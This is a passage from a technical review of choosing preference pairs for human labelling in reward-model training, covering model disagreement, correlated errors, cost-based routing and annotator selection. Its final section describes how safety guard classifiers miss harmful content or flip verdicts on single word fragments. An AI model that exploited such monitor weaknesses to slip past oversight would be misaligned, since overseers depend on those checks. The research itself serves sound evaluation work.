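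These numbers should not be applied directly to preference data. CIFAR-10 images have correct labels, and the classifiers learned them so well that they were confident about almost every image. The reward models tested on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 matched only about two-thirds of human votes, so their margins can be small for many reasons besides disagreement among people. Singh and Pakrashi point out a likely cause of the mismatch on CIFAR-10, which is that training on a single label per image gives a model no information about how many people would have chosen another one. Most preference datasets have the same limitation, and the AUROC results suggest that the mismatch in preference data is at least as bad. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) found more generally, across 11 indicators and 29 models, that human and model-based assessments of difficulty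 need not match.

### Asking a model to predict the vote

A model could be confident in its own answer and still predict that people would disagree with each other. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can predict this disagreement when asked. They used posts labelled for hate speech or emotion and preference votes from HelpSteer2.

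If a share p of annotators answers yes, the variance of the vote is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote. Ni and colleagues compared two ways of using a model to predict this variance. They either asked the model ten times for the most likely label and counted its answers, or asked it directly what share of annotators would say yes. Predictions from the direct question correlated better with the real variance in 95% of 120 comparisons. Counting repeated answers is close to measuring the model's own hesitation, so this is further evidence that a model's hesitation is a poor substitute for asking it to predict how people will answer.

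Even the direct question worked badly on preferences. The best correlation on HelpSteer2 was 0.23 among models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, compared with 0.46 on hate speech.

Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller relatives, which learned to reason partly by solving problems with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. On the examples that divided people most, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in only 9 of 50 comparisons. Longer reasoning rarely improved their results. Prompting the chat models to reason step by step did help, so reasoning itself may not be the problem. In a sample of 40 cases where DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart made different predictions, DeepSeek-R1 usually made its prediction as if everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the chat model more often took annotators' different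 backgrounds into account.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may predict disagreement better. But a developer can't assume they do just because they score higher on other tasks. In the experiments, larger models improved more at predicting the majority label than at predicting strong disagreement.

### When models disagree with each other

A developer can compare the answers of several models instead of asking just one. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* provides the most encouraging evidence for this. Three doctoral students and 13 language models coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, deciding, for instance, whether a passage was about taxes. For each text, the researchers calculated the chance that two models drawn at random with replacement give different answers. This equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models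 that answered yes.

In the seven studies where the students agreed most, the measure averaged 0.075 on texts with a unanimous human vote and 0.250 on texts that split the students. In the other seven studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. With 13 models, a value of 0.25 corresponds to about two dissenting models. The 165 crowd workers who judged some of the texts also disagreed more on those that divided the models.

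Cross-model disagreement was about three times as high where people disagreed, a much clearer relationship than reward margins showed on preference pairs. But the tasks were also quite different. The students worked without training or discussion, from codebooks that the researchers had reconstructed from published articles, and many of their disagreements probably came from unclear rules. People and models can both read a vague rule in more than one way. But disagreements about how long an answer should be depend on the reader's taste, and 13 models might all have the same taste.

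Zhang, Sleight and colleagues also looked for unclear rules when they stress-tested OpenAI's model spec. They generated scenarios in which two values conflict and collected responses from 12 models. Another language model rated each response from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. They calculated the standard deviation of the ratings across models for each value and used the larger of the two as the disagreement score.

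They then checked the responses of five OpenAI models against the spec. The cases where all five failed matter most, because when very different responses all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable option. All five failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, 4.6 times as often. When the researchers grouped scenarios by disagreement score, the rate rose from 0.7% in the lowest group to 9.7% in the highest, about a 13-fold increase.

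Disagreement can therefore help a developer find places where the spec needs work. But even in the highest-disagreement group, all five models failed in only 9.7% of scenarios. Three language models, rather than humans, judged compliance by majority vote, and their agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.42). If one judge's objection was enough to fail a response, the 9.7% rose to 49.4%. The scenarios were synthetic and designed to create conflicts, so the rates may differ in ordinary use. Disagreement also missed cases like the vaccine essay, which all the OpenAI models refused to write.

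Rhodes questions whether models share doubts at all. He asked four models whether a fixed check could settle each of 231 conditions taken from regulatory texts. GPT-4o said yes for 41 of them and Llama-3.1-70B for 145. Rhodes calls this confident contradiction, since models that recognised a borderline case should have hedged. But the instructions prohibited hedging and required a single label, so the models could not express doubt.

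All but two of GPT-4o's 41 conditions were also among Llama's 145, so the two models may instead have had a similar sense of which conditions were easier to check but drawn the line in different places. Rewording the conditions without changing their meaning also revealed some hidden uncertainty. Claude Opus reversed 33% of its labels on contested conditions and 5% on clear ones, while GPT-4o reversed 44% and 7%. A developer with access to only one model might learn more from rewording an example than from reading the model's answer once. However, two of Rhodes's models showed little of this instability on the same test.

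Agreement was also less reliable on some texts than others. When all four models answered that a fixed check would be enough, they were right 97% of the time on regulatory text but only 83% of the time on the operating rules of an AI agent, where all four tended to answer yes.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Suppose three automatic labellers each get 10% of 100,000 preference pairs wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on about 100 pairs. If they make exactly the same errors, all three will be wrong on 10,000 pairs and disagree on none. Ignoring ties, a preference pair has only two possible labels, so two labellers that are both wrong always agree.

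Real models fall somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors were more similar when the models came from the same company and, in a larger set of 349 models, when they shared an architecture. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

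More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these shared features. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this similarity, since good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. Where the errors are real, a committee of the best available models may be the least likely to expose its members' errors.

Models trained on similar material can acquire the same gaps and assumptions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests three sources of similarity: overlapping internet text, preference training that rewards similar kinds of answers, and the transformer architecture that nearly all language models use. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Those figures probably overstate the similarity, because surprising events cause errors for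 every forecaster. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

Models also make similar creative choices. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The embeddings of the responses formed two main clusters, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. If the models' judgments are as alike as their writing, a panel of models could agree on which of two poems is better even when human readers are evenly split.

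A committee made by retraining one reward model has even less variety. If every member uses the same frozen embedding, and the embedding doesn't capture the extra zero in the heater manual, no member can learn to detect it. The members may also all learn from the same labels to favour tidy prose, and then approve the same painkiller dose. Disagreement scores can't reveal errors that every member shares, so developers still need an audit sample.

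### Learning disagreement from repeated labels

A more direct approach is to train a model to predict which pairs will divide people, using examples with several votes each.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this by replacing each response's single reward with a normal distribution, which has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. For responses A and B, the difference in reward then has mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

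σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B,

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. During training, the researchers set ρ higher for pairs that more annotators had called a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. This gives a probability for every possible vote, and training brings these probabilities closer to the votes people actually cast.

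Suppose two pairs of responses both have a mean difference of zero. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.4, the model predicts that 79% of people will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 20% will call it a tie and 45% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two responses. An ordinary reward model gives both pairs a margin of zero.

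To rank pairs by expected disagreement, the researchers used a score equivalent to

λ(σ_A + σ_B) − |μ_A − μ_B|,

with λ tuned on separate data. It looks almost the same as Zhao and Jun's remaining uncertainty, w − |θᵀz|. The difference is in the first term. The width w shrinks as labels accumulate, but σ represents how much people differ, so more labels only make the estimate of it more accurate.

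This model reached an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 without becoming less accurate at predicting preferences. Another version predicted the full distribution of scores from 1 to 5 and flagged responses likely to receive both extremes. It did best on HelpSteer2, at 0.65, but was slightly less accurate at predicting preferences. The paper's headline gain of 0.16 is over ordinary Bradley–Terry models, which scored slightly below chance. An older method that also predicts a mean and a variance, but learns only from which response won, reached 0.55 and 0.57, so the extra information about ties and strength of preference seems to matter.

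Suppose that 15% of the developer's 100,000 pairs are sharply divided, as in HelpSteer2, and that the scores of divided and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.65, the 5,000 highest-scoring pairs would include about 1,700 divided ones, compared with 750 in a random 5,000. This is a useful improvement, but it would still miss about 13,300 divided pairs. The true performance may be somewhat better than the AUROC suggests, because a vote among only a few people can miss a real division, and the test then counts a correct prediction of disagreement as an error.

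A normal distribution has only one peak, so it can't properly represent a split where some people give a response a 1 and others give it a 5. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model whose predictions can have several peaks. On the repeated HelpSteer2 ratings, the model predicted several peaks more often for examples with stronger human disagreement.

Another option is to predict how each annotator would vote. Xu and Jurgens describe models that combine an embedding of the text with an embedding of the annotator, so the spread of the predicted votes estimates the disagreement. Such models can learn that one group of people objects to something another group accepts. But training them requires a record of who gave each label, and few public datasets include much information about their annotators.

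Training on several people's labels for each example doesn't always teach a model to predict disagreement. Ni and colleagues trained two small language models to predict the share of people who would vote each way. On hate speech, the better one reached a variance correlation of 0.55, higher than any large model they had prompted. On randomly chosen HelpSteer2 pairs, the two models' correlations were only 0.003 and 0.020. On the subset with the strongest disagreement, both models' predicted shares were off by only about 0.1, but they may have learned to predict a split every time. A model that answered 50% for every pair would also be off by 0.1 when five people split 3–2. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found some signal in the same dataset, perhaps because they used a much larger model and kept the strength of each preference.

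The main cost is the labels. At one to ten dollars each, MultiPref's 40,000 judgments would cost between $40,000 and $400,000. Jiang and colleagues needed 12,500 votes to get 25 opinions on each of only 500 pairs. But the developer needs repeated votes only on enough pairs to train a predictor, which can then score the rest of the pool cheaply.

Public data could reduce the cost further. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four preference datasets with several labels per comparison, each with roughly 8,000 to 40,000 pairs. A predictor trained on them might not work as well for a developer with different users or guidelines, so the developer would still need some repeated votes from their own annotators to test it.

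### The missing test of embedding distance

None of these studies tests whether the distance between embeddings predicts how people will split on a preference pair, and there doesn't appear to be a published test. The classifiers Kirin trained predicted which response a person preferred, not whether others would agree. Rair and colleagues compared regions of an embedding space with human disagreement, but they used tweets rather than preference pairs, and the useful signal came from the mix of human labels in a region, not from distance alone.

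The test would take fairly little work, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual votes for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Researchers could embed the roughly 22,000 pairs, calculate distance, density, leverage and the entropy of neighbouring labels, and check which of these scores ranks the pairs that annotators disagreed on above the rest. They should also try two simpler scores, the difference in length between the responses and whether either one is a refusal. Length and refusals account for many of the disagreements in these datasets, so the embedding scores add nothing if they can't beat these two.

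## Deciding what goes to a person, and to whom

A developer who knew exactly which pairs are hard for the model and which ones divide people would still have to decide which are worth a person's time. A human answer helps only to the extent that it is better than the model's, and on a question that divides people evenly, it may be no better.

### The cost of asking

Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026) turn this into a rule in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*. For each question, a router can accept the model's prediction, consult a more reliable source, or abstain. Consulting and abstaining each carry their own fixed penalty, and the router chooses the option with the lowest penalty.

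Take a yes-or-no question to which a share q of people would answer yes, while the model predicts yes with probability p. Squared loss charges the model (y − p)², where y is 1 if a randomly chosen person says yes and 0 if they say no. Averaged over people, the loss is

q(1 − q) + (q − p)².

The term q(1 − q) is the irreducible loss. Even a model that knew the exact share would incur it, because people give different answers. The term (q − p)² is the reducible loss, which is the penalty for getting the share wrong. A source that knows q removes the reducible loss but not the irreducible loss. If consulting costs c and abstaining costs b, the totals are:

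- predict: q(1 − q) + (q − p)²
- consult: q(1 − q) + c
- abstain: b

Now take two questions on which the model says 0.5, with c = 0.05 and b = 0.2.

| | 95% of people would say yes | People split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 0.0475 | 0.25 |
| Reducible loss | 0.2025 | 0 |
| Cost of predicting | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cost of consulting | **0.0975** | 0.30 |
| Cost of abstaining | 0.2 | **0.2** |

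The router should consult on the question with the 95% majority, which resembles the bleach question, and abstain on the evenly split one, which resembles the dog question.

Consulting is better than predicting whenever the reducible loss exceeds c, however uncertain the model is overall. Abstaining is better than consulting when the irreducible loss exceeds b − c, which happens with these values of b and c when the minority is larger than about 18%.

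This counts against the premise that ambiguous examples gain most from human judgment. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 but only 5% of people would say yes, the reducible loss is 0.81, four times as much as in the table. Confident errors are therefore the most valuable examples to send to a person, but they are also the hardest to find from the model's own predictions.

### Estimating what a person would add

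Because q isn't known in advance, Peale and colleagues estimate the losses from a calibration set in which each example has several independent labels. They group the examples by the model's predicted class and confidence, average the two kinds of loss within each group, and choose the action with the lowest estimated loss for the whole group.

On synthetic data, this worked much better than consulting people about the examples with the highest total uncertainty. On three real datasets (the CIFAR-10H pictures and the sentence pairs in SNLI and ChaosNLI), ranking by total uncertainty did about as well once the researchers had calibrated the model so that its probabilities matched the label frequencies. Groups with more of one kind of loss tended to have more of the other, so both methods chose similar examples. A separate model trained to predict the reducible loss sometimes did better than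 either method, as long as the loss function stayed the same.

The method also lets a developer change the prices or the loss function without retraining anything, for example to penalize one kind of mistake more than another. On SNLI, the separately trained predictor got worse as the loss function moved away from the one it was trained on. Allowing all three actions also led to a lower total cost than allowing only two.

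The grouping can hide the difference that the cost model is meant to detect. Both questions in the table have a prediction of 0.5, so they would fall into the same group. If the group contained equal numbers of each kind, consulting would cost 0.199 on average and abstaining 0.2, so the router would consult on every question in the group. Treating the two kinds separately would lower the average cost to 0.149.

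Separating them requires information besides the model's prediction. Peale and colleagues suggest features such as the blurriness of an image. In one synthetic test, ten groups based on the input could support better decisions than thirty based on the model's predictions. For preference pairs, clusters of embeddings are an obvious candidate. If past votes were split on punishing pets but not on household chemicals, a new pair's cluster would indicate whether to expect a split. Peale and colleagues didn't test this, but it is probably the most promising use of representation geometry in a router.

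Estimating irreducible loss would require several votes per example, because too few votes understate disagreement. With k votes per example, the measured irreducible loss averages only (k − 1)/k of its true value. With one vote it is always zero, so every human disagreement looks like a mistake by the model. With two votes, the evenly split question appears to have an irreducible loss of 0.125 on average. The total loss from consulting a person then appears to be 0.175, and the router wrongly consults one. Peale and colleagues recommend a corrected estimate when votes are few, but no correction can recover the amount of disagreement from single votes.

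### Why training data is different

The consulted source in the worked example knows the exact share of people who would say yes. An annotator supplies one vote. Peale and colleagues note that their framework can treat a person's opinion as a random draw from the population and charge for each person asked. If the average of k votes replaces the model's prediction, the expected loss is

q(1 − q)(1 + 1/k).

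With one vote, the loss from consulting on the question with the 95% majority rises from 0.0975 to 0.145, which is still the lowest of the options. On the evenly split question it rises to 0.55, more than twice the loss from keeping the model's prediction. A second vote is never worthwhile with these values, because it reduces the loss by more than the 0.05 it adds only when people are so divided that abstaining is better anyway.

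Another difference is that a training label affects more than one answer. In the four-pair example, pair C was worth labelling because it would teach the model how much people value humour. That benefit shows up on other pairs, so the loss on C doesn't include it. A developer who labelled only the pairs with the highest reducible loss could spend the whole budget correcting isolated mistakes and teach the model little else.

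Abstaining also has different consequences in training than in deployment, where it leaves a user without an answer. Leaving out one training pair in 100,000 does almost no harm, and if the rule's penalty for abstaining were set that low, it would leave out every pair. The harm becomes significant only when a developer leaves out a whole topic, such as punishing dogs. Users will still ask the finished model about that topic, and its answer will depend on whatever it learned from other topics.

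### Learning from results which labels to buy

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, avoid these theoretical problems by measuring directly which human labels improve a reward model. Their router, HyPER, chooses between a human label and a language model's label for each preference pair. It works like this:

1. The researchers build many versions of a dataset, each with a different mix of human and AI labels.
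2. They train a reward model on each version and record its score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.
3. They fit a quadratic regression that predicts the score from how many pairs with each trait went to people. The traits include the length of the prompt and the similarity of the two responses.
4. The regression predicts scores for many new mixes, and the researchers use the mix with the highest prediction.

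HyPER uses descriptive traits where other routers use distances or directions among embeddings. Reward models trained on its chosen mixes of human and AI labels scored 7–13% better on RewardBench than those trained on either kind alone. The gain was 2–3% when the reward models picked the best of several responses on other benchmarks. This smaller figure may be a better guide to practical value, since the regression was trained to maximise the RewardBench score.

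Prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity benefited most from human labels. In *Hybrid preferences*, a blog post about the project, Miranda (2024) suggests that simple examples may not need a person and that the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for models. If so, a router that sends people the hardest examples will include some that they may judge no better than models do.

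The team collected new human labels through the annotation platform Prolific to build MultiPref, and used existing human labels for its tests on other datasets such as HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, a mix with about 37% human labels beat a fully human-labelled dataset, so replacing the right human labels with AI labels can improve the data as well as save money. But each observation for the regression requires training another reward model, and the regression can't distinguish pairs with the same traits, which could easily include the bleach and dog questions.

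### Reading a reward model's scores

RLTHF, in which people correct some of a language model's labels, selects those labels using the distribution of a reward model's scores instead of embeddings. For each pair of responses, Xu and colleagues compute how much higher the reward model scores the one the language model preferred. A negative margin means the reward model's scores contradict a label it was trained on.

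The software sorts the pairs from the highest margin to the lowest and looks for two bends in the resulting curve. Above the upper bend, the "elbow", the labels are mostly right. Below the lower bend, the "knee", they are much less reliable. If the elbow is at a margin of 2, the software flips the labels of pairs below −2 without human review, and people start checking at −2. The next reward model trains on the corrected labels and on the pairs a safe distance above the knee, and the process repeats.

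This method differs from small-margin selection because it compares two judgments of the same pair. A rule that ignored the sign would treat a pair with a margin of −2 as clear, but this method treats it as a likely labelling error. The painkiller pair would still go unflagged if both models scored tidy prose higher.

On Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised the reward model's accuracy to 89.6%, from 74.7% with the language model GPT-4o alone. On summaries of Reddit posts, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Using the same number of human labels on random pairs produced only small gains.

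The choice of pairs explains only part of this. Xu and colleagues also repeated each human-labelled pair four times in the training data and left out the AI-labelled pairs closest to the knee. Without either step, accuracy on the Anthropic data after five rounds was 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method and 75.0% at the start. Evidently, a few thousand well-chosen labels can have little effect when mixed with many wrong ones. The random baseline mixed human and AI labels without these two steps, so its poor result doesn't show how random pairs would do with them.

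The "human" answers in these experiments came from existing datasets. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original labels, flipped those that contradicted its predictions (25% of the Anthropic labels and 20% of the Reddit ones), and treated the result as the truth. The flipping probably corrected many real mistakes, because a language model trained on the flipped Anthropic labels beat the starting model 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the original labels. But it would also erase minority preferences. The simulated annotators therefore gave much more predictable answers than real people would on the same pairs.

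### Contested pairs: leave them out or discuss them

Under the cost model, the router should abstain on an evenly divided question. Many researchers apply the same logic when cleaning training data. Others see a divided vote as a reason to ask more people.

The argument for leaving contested pairs out is that their labels are unreliable and training on them does harm. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that DPO treats a 3–2 vote exactly like a 5–0 vote and pushes the model just as hard towards the winner. Their method estimates how reliable each annotator is, infers the most probable true preference for each pair, drops the pairs it infers to be ties, and gives each remaining pair the weight

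½ [1 + tanh((1 − H)/λ)].

H is the entropy of the vote after weighting each annotator by reliability, and λ is a constant. An evenly split vote gets a weight of 0.5, and a unanimous one gets nearly 1 if λ is small. Huang and colleagues report better results than with standard training methods. This is consistent with the finding in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that pairs with uncertain winners made poor training data for DPO.

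*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, describes a stricter filter. Three language models judged each pair, and the researchers discarded every pair on which the models split 2–1. Four people then checked 50 retained and 50 discarded pairs. Where the people reached a consensus, the models' label matched it for 77.4% of the retained pairs and 57.9% of the discarded ones.

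The researchers take this as support for discarding the pairs, and it does show that the filter removed bad labels. But the comparison covers only pairs on which people reached a consensus, so people could have supplied good labels for those discarded pairs, where the models were wrong about 42% of the time. The figures are rough because there are so few pairs, but they support asking people to judge the pairs on which the models disagree at least as well as they support discarding them.

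Weighting by reliability has a different problem, which is that it can penalize annotators for their values. Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has a single true preference, though they describe this as a statistical device rather than a claim that only one answer is right. An annotator who often disagrees with the others gets a low reliability score, and it's impossible to tell from the votes alone whether the annotator is careless or belongs to a group with different values. On questions of safety, the method could therefore reduce the influence of the people most likely to notice a particular harm.

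The argument for discussion is that a divided vote on a question of values often reveals a gap in the rules. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked crowd workers to rate the similarity of 50 word pairs and the toxicity of 50 Wikipedia comments. Each person marked a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single point. A wide range meant the person was unsure, while narrow ranges in different places meant people were sure but disagreed.

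Small groups then discussed their ratings online, and each group had to propose a guideline that would prevent similar disagreements. One guideline was that statements about policies rather than people are not toxic. New annotators rated the items again with the guidelines added to their instructions. Among the 10% of items with the most disagreement, disagreement fell by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Some decline is likely whenever researchers remeasure the most extreme items, but disagreement on the same items did not fall significantly when annotators received more context instead of guidelines.

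This is weak evidence, because a tenth of 50 is only five items. Over all the items, the new guidelines had no significant effect, and average disagreement rose slightly. Some of the guidelines were narrow or vague. The guidelines also left people less sure of their ratings on the most disputed word pairs, perhaps by drawing attention to more ways words can be similar. Discussion seems to help with the worst disputes and to waste money elsewhere. It cost about $8 an item in wages, compared with 30 to 50 cents for an ordinary rating.

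Both sides are right about some pairs. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in the preference datasets, and the developer loses little by leaving out a pair if people disagree because one answer is longer. But if they disagree about whether a chatbot should explain how to confine a dog, leaving the pair out means the model will still either explain or not, without anyone having chosen which.

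### Matching the response to the cause

The better response to an example depends on why it is hard, and a router that only decides between a person and a machine accounts for little of this.

| Why the pair is hard | Who should handle it | What goes into the training data |
|---|---|---|
| The model hasn't learned the answer | One ordinary annotator | The label |
| A fact is hard to check | One expert, with time and the source | The checked label |
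| The public is divided over values | A panel | The share of votes, or labels under a rule the panel proposes |
| The rule is unclear | Whoever writes the guidelines | New labels under the revised rule |
| Tastes differ | Nobody, or a few annotators | A soft label, or nothing |

Collecting more votes can make a label less accurate when a fact is hard to check. Suppose each hurried annotator has a 30% chance of noticing the missing zero in the heater summary and labeling it correctly. A majority vote of eleven such annotators would then be right only 8% of the time. One expert who checks page 41 of the manual gets the label right and costs less than eleven quick votes.

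The dog question should go to a panel rather than an expert, because a panel can show how opinion is divided. A vet can say whether half an hour in a bathroom harms the dog, but not how much weight the public puts on training methods that avoid punishment. If the developer wants the model to follow one policy, someone has to choose it openly and write it down. The annotators can then apply it to similar pairs.

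A soft label records the share of votes instead of the winner. If a share q of annotators preferred the first response, training maximises

q log σ(θᵀz) + (1 − q) log(1 − σ(θᵀz)),

which is highest when the predicted probability equals q. A 6–4 vote then pulls the margin towards log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A majority label pulls it upward without limit. Training on all ten votes separately has the same effect, apart from giving the pair ten times the weight. Soft labels therefore need no special method, only a dataset that keeps every vote.

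To use the table, a developer has to find out why an example is hard, and Chen and Zhang's ranges are one inexpensive way to do that. If two or three annotators mark wide ranges, they probably need more context or time. In the experiment, adding context, such as the comment a Wikipedia user was replying to, reduced uncertainty on the most ambiguous items by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. If the annotators' ranges are narrow but don't overlap, the example needs a panel or a clearer rule. For preference pairs, annotators could also choose a reason from a short list, such as "I can't verify this" or "the guidelines don't cover this". A few quick votes could then determine which pairs need an expert or a discussion.

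### Which annotator to ask

Annotators differ in what they know and what they value, so the choice of annotator also affects what a model learns from a label. In *The Expertise Problem* (2022), simulated robots learned more from synthetic teachers when the algorithm asked the most expert teacher each time instead of a random one. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) reports a similar advantage for an algorithm that could choose its teacher in a simulated conference-recommendation task.

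The most expert annotator isn't always the most informative one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend D-optimal selection so that it chooses the pair and the annotator together. They give each annotator a reliability r for each topic, and the probability that the annotator prefers the first response becomes

p = σ(r θᵀz).

An annotator with r = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large r always picks the response with the higher reward. A label adds r²p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the Fisher information, so on a near-tie, an annotator with r = 2 provides four times as much information as one with r = 1. When the margin is 3, the annotator with r = 1 provides about 4.6 times as much as the one with r = 2.

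A reliable annotator's answer is almost certain in advance, so it adds little information about how much better one response is than the other. A less reliable annotator sometimes picks the worse response, and how often that happens depends on the size of this gap, so their answers help to measure it. Liu and colleagues conclude, for instance, that a developer should not send legal questions only to lawyers.

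This advice is risky for pairs like the painkiller one. The reward model predicts a large margin for the wrong response, so the formula favours a less reliable annotator on a pair where a pharmacist would be most likely to catch the mistake. The formula also assumes that errors become rarer as the gap widens, in exactly the way the model specifies. A developer who fine-tunes directly on the labels has another reason to prefer the expert, because each mistaken label becomes a wrong training example.

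Liu and colleagues tested the method on PRISM, with annotators sorted into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics. After 5,000 labels, each reward model chose among the two to four responses PRISM recorded for each question. The responses chosen by the model trained with the full method had an average human score of 69.7, compared with 68.7 for random selection. With larger batches, the scores were 69.8 and 69.3. Using the method to choose only the pairs, and picking annotators at random, gave about 68.4 at both batch sizes, which was worse than random selection.

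This suggests that choosing who to ask matters at least as much as choosing what to ask about, but the gains are small. The method also needs estimates of each group's reliability before it starts, and these come from earlier preference data that the budget of 5,000 doesn't include.

A developer who wants to know how opinion is divided should choose people differently. In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) tested ways to get minority views into the data. One uses embeddings to pick the annotator whose past examples are least like the new example. Another picks the annotator who has most often given the label that is rarest so far. A third represents each annotator by the examples they have labelled and the labels they gave, and picks the one least like the other available annotators.

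They tried these methods on 990 chatbot conversations that 172 people had rated for safety, with about 73 ratings per conversation. Compared with training on all the ratings, the new methods used roughly a third fewer ratings and predicted individual annotators better, but choosing annotators at random, one at a time, achieved most of the same gain. Picking the least similar annotator best predicted the ratings of the worst-served tenth of annotators. It also predicted the overall vote least accurately, because it overrepresented unusual raters in the data.

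The choice of annotator made less difference on tweets with only about four ratings each, and van der Meer and colleagues conclude that their approach needs a large and varied pool of annotators. MultiPref also has four votes per pair. No selection rule can find a view that nobody in the pool holds, so a developer who wants minority views on contested pairs has to recruit a broader group of annotators first.

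## Errors that self-selection hides

Even a router that sends every difficult pair to the right annotator leaves 95,000 of the 100,000 pairs unread. The argument for routing depends on the assumption that those pairs are safe to leave unread. Under self-selection, the model in training determines which of its examples people check, so that assumption rests on the model's own estimate of where it is weak. This estimate can be badly wrong even when the model isn't behaving strategically.

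### Errors with high confidence

Confident errors like the painkiller pair, which researchers call unknown unknowns, are common in language models. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) started with trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They added a short framing to each question, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the answer became wrong. They measured confidence in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token, and set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above this threshold, so a person who reviewed only the low-confidence answers would have missed them.

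Instruction tuning, which most deployed models go through, made confidence less useful. About 20% of the wrong answers from the base version of Mistral 7B had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the instruction-tuned version had a probability of at least 0.9. In a follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found that methods for reducing false answers could work well on average and still fail disproportionately on the confident ones. Classifiers trained on the model's internal states to catch these cases did better, but only by 1–5%. The models date from 2024 and the framings tended to provoke errors, so the percentages don't transfer to preference data.

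According to *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025), errors from missing knowledge often come with high uncertainty, whereas errors from false knowledge usually come with low uncertainty. This suggests a reason self-selection could hide errors even in a model that had never learned the right answer.

Shortcuts are another cause. Guard models are classifiers that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, and most learn to predict only a one-word verdict. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Reconstructed* that such a model can rely on any feature that separates the two classes in training. When they revealed prompts to several guards a piece at a time, the predicted chance of harm often jumped from low to nearly 100% at one fragment, such as "credit card details". Moving the fragment could reverse the verdict. WildGuard, one of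 the most accurate guards they tested, labeled as safe only 77% of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

Their own guard instead compares how well each label explains the whole text:

s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe).

A positive score means "unsafe", and every word contributes to it. The gap between this guard's confidence and its accuracy averaged 8.8 percentage points, compared with 13.8 for Qwen3Guard, and the guard made fewer errors than Qwen3Guard at over 90% confidence.

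Even a well-calibrated model can miss harmful items among the examples it doesn't send to humans. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that dedicated guards had better calibration and fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Harm is easy to miss when it is expressed without obviously harmful words. For example, one general-purpose model passed a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

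Cheap labels may make the problem worse. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. On three of the four base models tested, 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2, which cost $28, produced a better classifier than 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. But the classifiers trained on model labels were more confident in their errors. Confidence was above 0.90 for 2–14% of errors with human labels, 11–30% with GPT-5.2's labels, and 21–39% with labels from the open model Qwen3.5. If a developer used the model's labels and sent only low-confidence comments to reviewers, the reviewers would therefore miss a larger share of the errors, even when the classifier was better overall.

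Hakimi and colleagues attribute the extra confidence to the source of the labels, but the comparison doesn't establish that. The classifiers that used model labels were also trained on more than six times as many labels, and more training data can raise confidence by itself.

The usual remedy is to check the model against a different one. In *An Active Learning Pipeline for NLU Error Detection in Conversational Agents*, Pascual, Bercher and colleagues (2023) ran two larger language models alongside a voice assistant's small classifier and sent people every request on which the three disagreed. On the company's own data, training on the 36% of examples chosen this way worked as well as training on the whole set, although the researchers did not compare it with a random 36%. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) similarly uses agreement between independent models for historical documents.

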